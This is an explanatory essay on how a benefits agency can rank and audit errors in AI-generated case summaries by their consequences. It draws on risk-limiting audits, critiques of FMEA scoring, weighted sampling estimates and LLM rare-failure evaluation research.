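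Many systems instead choose cases for human review by how uncertain the system's answer is. *HIRA* (2026) describes one that classifies documents for regulated industries and sends people the cases it can't settle. It sent 1,945 of 30,233 documents (6.4%), which took one reviewer about six working days. This is a good way to improve overall accuracy with little labour, but it is less suited to preventing wrongful refusals. A tool may have low confidence in a harmless detail, such as an employer's name, and high confidence in a false walking distance that could lead to a refusal.

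DWP's Targeted Case Review looks for fraud and mistakes in existing claims for Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes, although it isn't aimed at AI errors. By March 2025 around 6,000 staff were working on it and had reviewed 1.15 million claims, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) puts the savings at £581 million over three years, or about £505 a review. The savings were 11% more than DWP expected, even though only 20% of the claims reviewed in 2024-25 were incorrect, compared with the 24% it had expected.

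The savings figure depends on how the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) counts savings. DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025) gives over £1 billion in expected savings, perhaps because it includes savings in later years. Targeted Case Review examines claims already in payment and has a savings target, so it won't find people whom the department wrongly refused altogether.

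Election officials have a more precise way to match checking to consequences. In a *risk-limiting audit*, they compare randomly chosen paper ballots with the reported result until they have strong enough evidence that the reported winner actually won. If they never get that evidence, they count every ballot by hand. *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (2026) defines the risk limit as the maximum chance, fixed in advance, that the audit will miss a wrong outcome. Older audits were based on the chance that a sample would contain at least one error if the outcome was wrong. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) explains that officials can stop a risk-limiting audit before a full count, even after finding some errors, if the evidence for the outcome is strong.

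In *RAIRE*, Blom, Stuckey and Teague (2019) studied audits of elections in which voters rank the candidates. They found that, if the original count had no mistakes, officials would need to examine only a small fraction of the ballots to confirm the result in almost all the real elections with available data. A benefits officer could apply similar reasoning to a single file. If a claimant has 3 points and the unchecked entries could add at most 6, the total can't reach a threshold of 12, so the officer can stop checking.

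### Failure mode and effects analysis

Engineers and hospitals often rank possible failures with *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA). A team maps a process, lists the ways each step could go wrong, and scores each failure, usually from 1 to 10, on three scales. Severity is how bad the effect would be, occurrence is how often the failure happens, and detection is how hard it is to catch. The team multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number and deals with the failures that have the highest numbers first.

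The ranking rule also multiplies three quantities, but these are a number of decisions, a proportion and a sum of money, so doubling any of them doubles the loss. FMEA scores only put failures in order. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. For this reason, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, judged it invalid to multiply FMEA scores.

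They also list practical problems that an earlier critic, Bowles, identified. Multiplying the three scores can produce only 120 different numbers between 1 and 1,000, and very different failures can get the same number. For example, 24 combinations of scores give 60. Small changes in judgement can also reorder the list. A failure with a severity of 3 and other scores of 8 and 8 ties at 192 with one that has a severity of 8 and other scores of 3 and 8. If both severity scores go up by one point, the first failure rises to 256 but the second only to 216, although the second is still far more severe.

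Quality Digest (2020) gives a higher-stakes example from factories, where the older method multiplies a defect's scores for severity, occurrence and detection. A defect scored 10, 8 and 3 gets 240, the same as one scored 3, 8 and 10, even though the first can kill a customer and the second is a minor annoyance. The older method therefore also required attention to any defect with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its overall score. A newer car-industry manual replaces the multiplication with a table that gives most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. The American engineering body SAE International (2021) has added this "action priority" method to its standard.

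The same problem could arise with the benefit errors. A team might score the wrong employer 2 for severity, 9 for occurrence and 9 for detection, which multiply to 162. It might score the wrong walking distance 8, 4 and 5, which multiply to 160. The two products are almost identical, but one error changes 5 decisions a year and the other changes 120.

Hospitals still multiply the scores to get risk priority numbers. The *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026) uses these numbers for quality checks in particle therapy, while acknowledging that they can distort priorities. One reason to keep FMEA is that it needs no data on past errors, so a team can use it before an AI tool goes live. The ranking rule requires at least rough estimates.

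FMEA is most useful for drawing up the list of possible errors, but the list may have gaps. Shebl and colleagues studied two hospital teams that analysed the use of two antibiotics. Neither team listed omitted doses, the failures staff reported most often. AI can help fill such gaps. In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, language models found 79 possible failures in an automated radiotherapy planning system that earlier analyses had missed. The three rated high-risk all involved unclear roles or weak accountability.

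### Estimating outcome-change rates from a weighted sample

A simple random sample is a slow way to find out which errors matter. DWP's *Background Information and Methodology Note* (2026) reports that the department reviewed 1,384 PIP claims for its latest estimates, or 0.04% of the total. A random sample of that size from the invented agency's 100,000 files would contain about four wrong walking distances, too few to tell whether such errors change the outcome 40% or 10% of the time.

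Appeals can't be relied on to catch errors in AI summaries, because people who never see a summary may not know that they have anything to appeal against. Appeals do change some decisions. DWP's *Personal Independence Payment official statistics to April 2026* show that tribunals overturned 3% of initial decisions, and that DWP changed its decision in the claimant's favour before the hearing in 19% of appeals.

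The agency can instead take more cases from the groups where errors probably matter most, then correct for having done so:

1. Divide the cases into groups, for example by distance from the threshold and the amount of money at stake.
2. Sample a larger share of the important groups, but sample every group.
3. Rerun each sampled decision with the error corrected.
4. Count each result 1 ÷ (the share of its group sampled) times.

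Suppose audits have identified all 900 files with an omitted care note, and 200 of them are near the threshold. The agency reruns 100 of those 200 decisions, and 60 outcomes change. It also reruns 140 of the other 700, and 3 change. Each near-threshold case stands for two, and each of the others for five. The estimate is therefore

(60 × 2) + (3 × 5) = 135 changed decisions,

or 15% of the 900. Without the weights, the agency would divide 63 changes by 240 reruns and get 26%. The weighted estimate has a 95% interval of roughly 115 to 155 decisions. A simple random sample of the same size would give about 100 to 170. To estimate the yearly loss as well, the agency can multiply each changed decision by its weight and by the claimant's actual loss.

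Researchers who test AI models use similar methods. *Active testing* uses a second model to choose which answers are most useful to label, because labelling all of them costs too much (*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, 2025). *ProEval* (2026) describes weights that remove the bias this selection introduces, including a version for cases drawn one after another without replacement.

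A rarely sampled case with a huge weight can badly distort a weighted estimate. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), when the sample covered the failures poorly, weighted estimates were far too low if it missed them and far too high if it happened to include one. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) limits this problem by mixing targeted sampling with ordinary random sampling. If a fifth of the sample comes from random draws, no case can have more than five times its normal weight.

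The number of errors also depends on how strictly the auditors count. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, had AI reviewers examine suspected errors in notes from three commercial medical scribes. With the same model and evidence, the reviewers confirmed 9.3% of the suspected errors under strict instructions and 79.0% under lenient ones. An agency should count every kind of error by one written standard. Otherwise, a change in the ranking may reflect a change in the auditors' instructions.

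### Objections to ranking by consequence

An agency that looks only at a low overall average can miss heavy losses in one group. Suppose 90 of the 120 decisions changed by a wrong walking distance involve the 5,000 claimants who needed an interpreter. Their risk of a changed decision is 1.8%, nearly 60 times that of everyone else.

Calculating the loss separately for each group is a partial answer, and here it strengthens the case for checking. The 90 changed decisions account for £360,000 in losses, so checking all 5,000 files would save an average of £72 a file. Shah and colleagues also recommend auditing which groups a targeted system stops reviewing.

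The calculation can still leave a small group unprotected. Suppose 500 claimants use a language that makes each check cost £100, and the checks would prevent ten wrongful refusals, saving only £80 a file. If the agency skipped the checks because of their cost, those claimants would face a 2% risk of wrongful refusal. An agency should set a maximum risk for any group and meet it even where the checks cost more than they save. Lonkar proposes similar limits for critical kinds of error, so that good results elsewhere can't compensate for failing to meet one.

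The rule gives rare disasters enough weight only if somebody knows about them. An error that happened once a year and cost £2 million would outweigh all four errors in the table combined, but a sample will usually contain no example of it. Lonkar shows that it takes about 2,995 independent cases without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000.

Specialised sampling can help with disasters that someone has already thought of. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, repeatedly shift their sampling towards partly written answers that seem likely to end in a particular failure. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) instead uses extra tests to find failures that a brief first test missed. Neither method reliably estimates the risk of a disaster that nobody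 thought to look for. If an error could kill someone or wrongly imprison them, the agency should guard against it even when a sample contains no such errors.

Errors that the agency tolerates can also spread to other records. Fox and colleagues found that two of the three scribes sometimes recorded physical examinations for telephone consultations, when none could have taken place. A doctor who reads the note later may treat the examination as fact, even if the error made no difference to the original treatment.

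The ranking rule can allow for this if the agency counts later decisions too. Suppose another office uses each of the 5,000 wrong employer entries in one decision, and 3% of those decisions change as a result. That adds 150 changed decisions, which moves the wrong employer error from third place to first if the loss per decision is the same. These figures are hard to get because one office rarely knows how another uses its records, so it is safer to correct a known error in the record even when the correction doesn't change the original decision.

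Keeping track of harmless errors takes some effort. According to its methodology note, DWP no longer records certain claimant errors if they leave the award unchanged. That makes sense for statistics on money lost, but an agency also needs a list of the false entries it knows about.

A harmless error may also be a symptom of a fault that does harm elsewhere. If the tool names the wrong employer because it sometimes mixes up two claimants' files, it could also copy one person's medical history into another's summary. Ranking errors by kind would leave this fault near the bottom of the list.

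The agency should therefore rank the faults by the total losses from the errors each one causes. To do that, it has to investigate some errors that did no damage. If mixed-up files cause 10% of the wrong-employer errors, tracing 30 randomly chosen ones to their source has about a 96% chance of finding at least one caused by a mix-up. If mixed-up files cause only 1%, the chance is about 26%, so a single small investigation can't rule the fault out.
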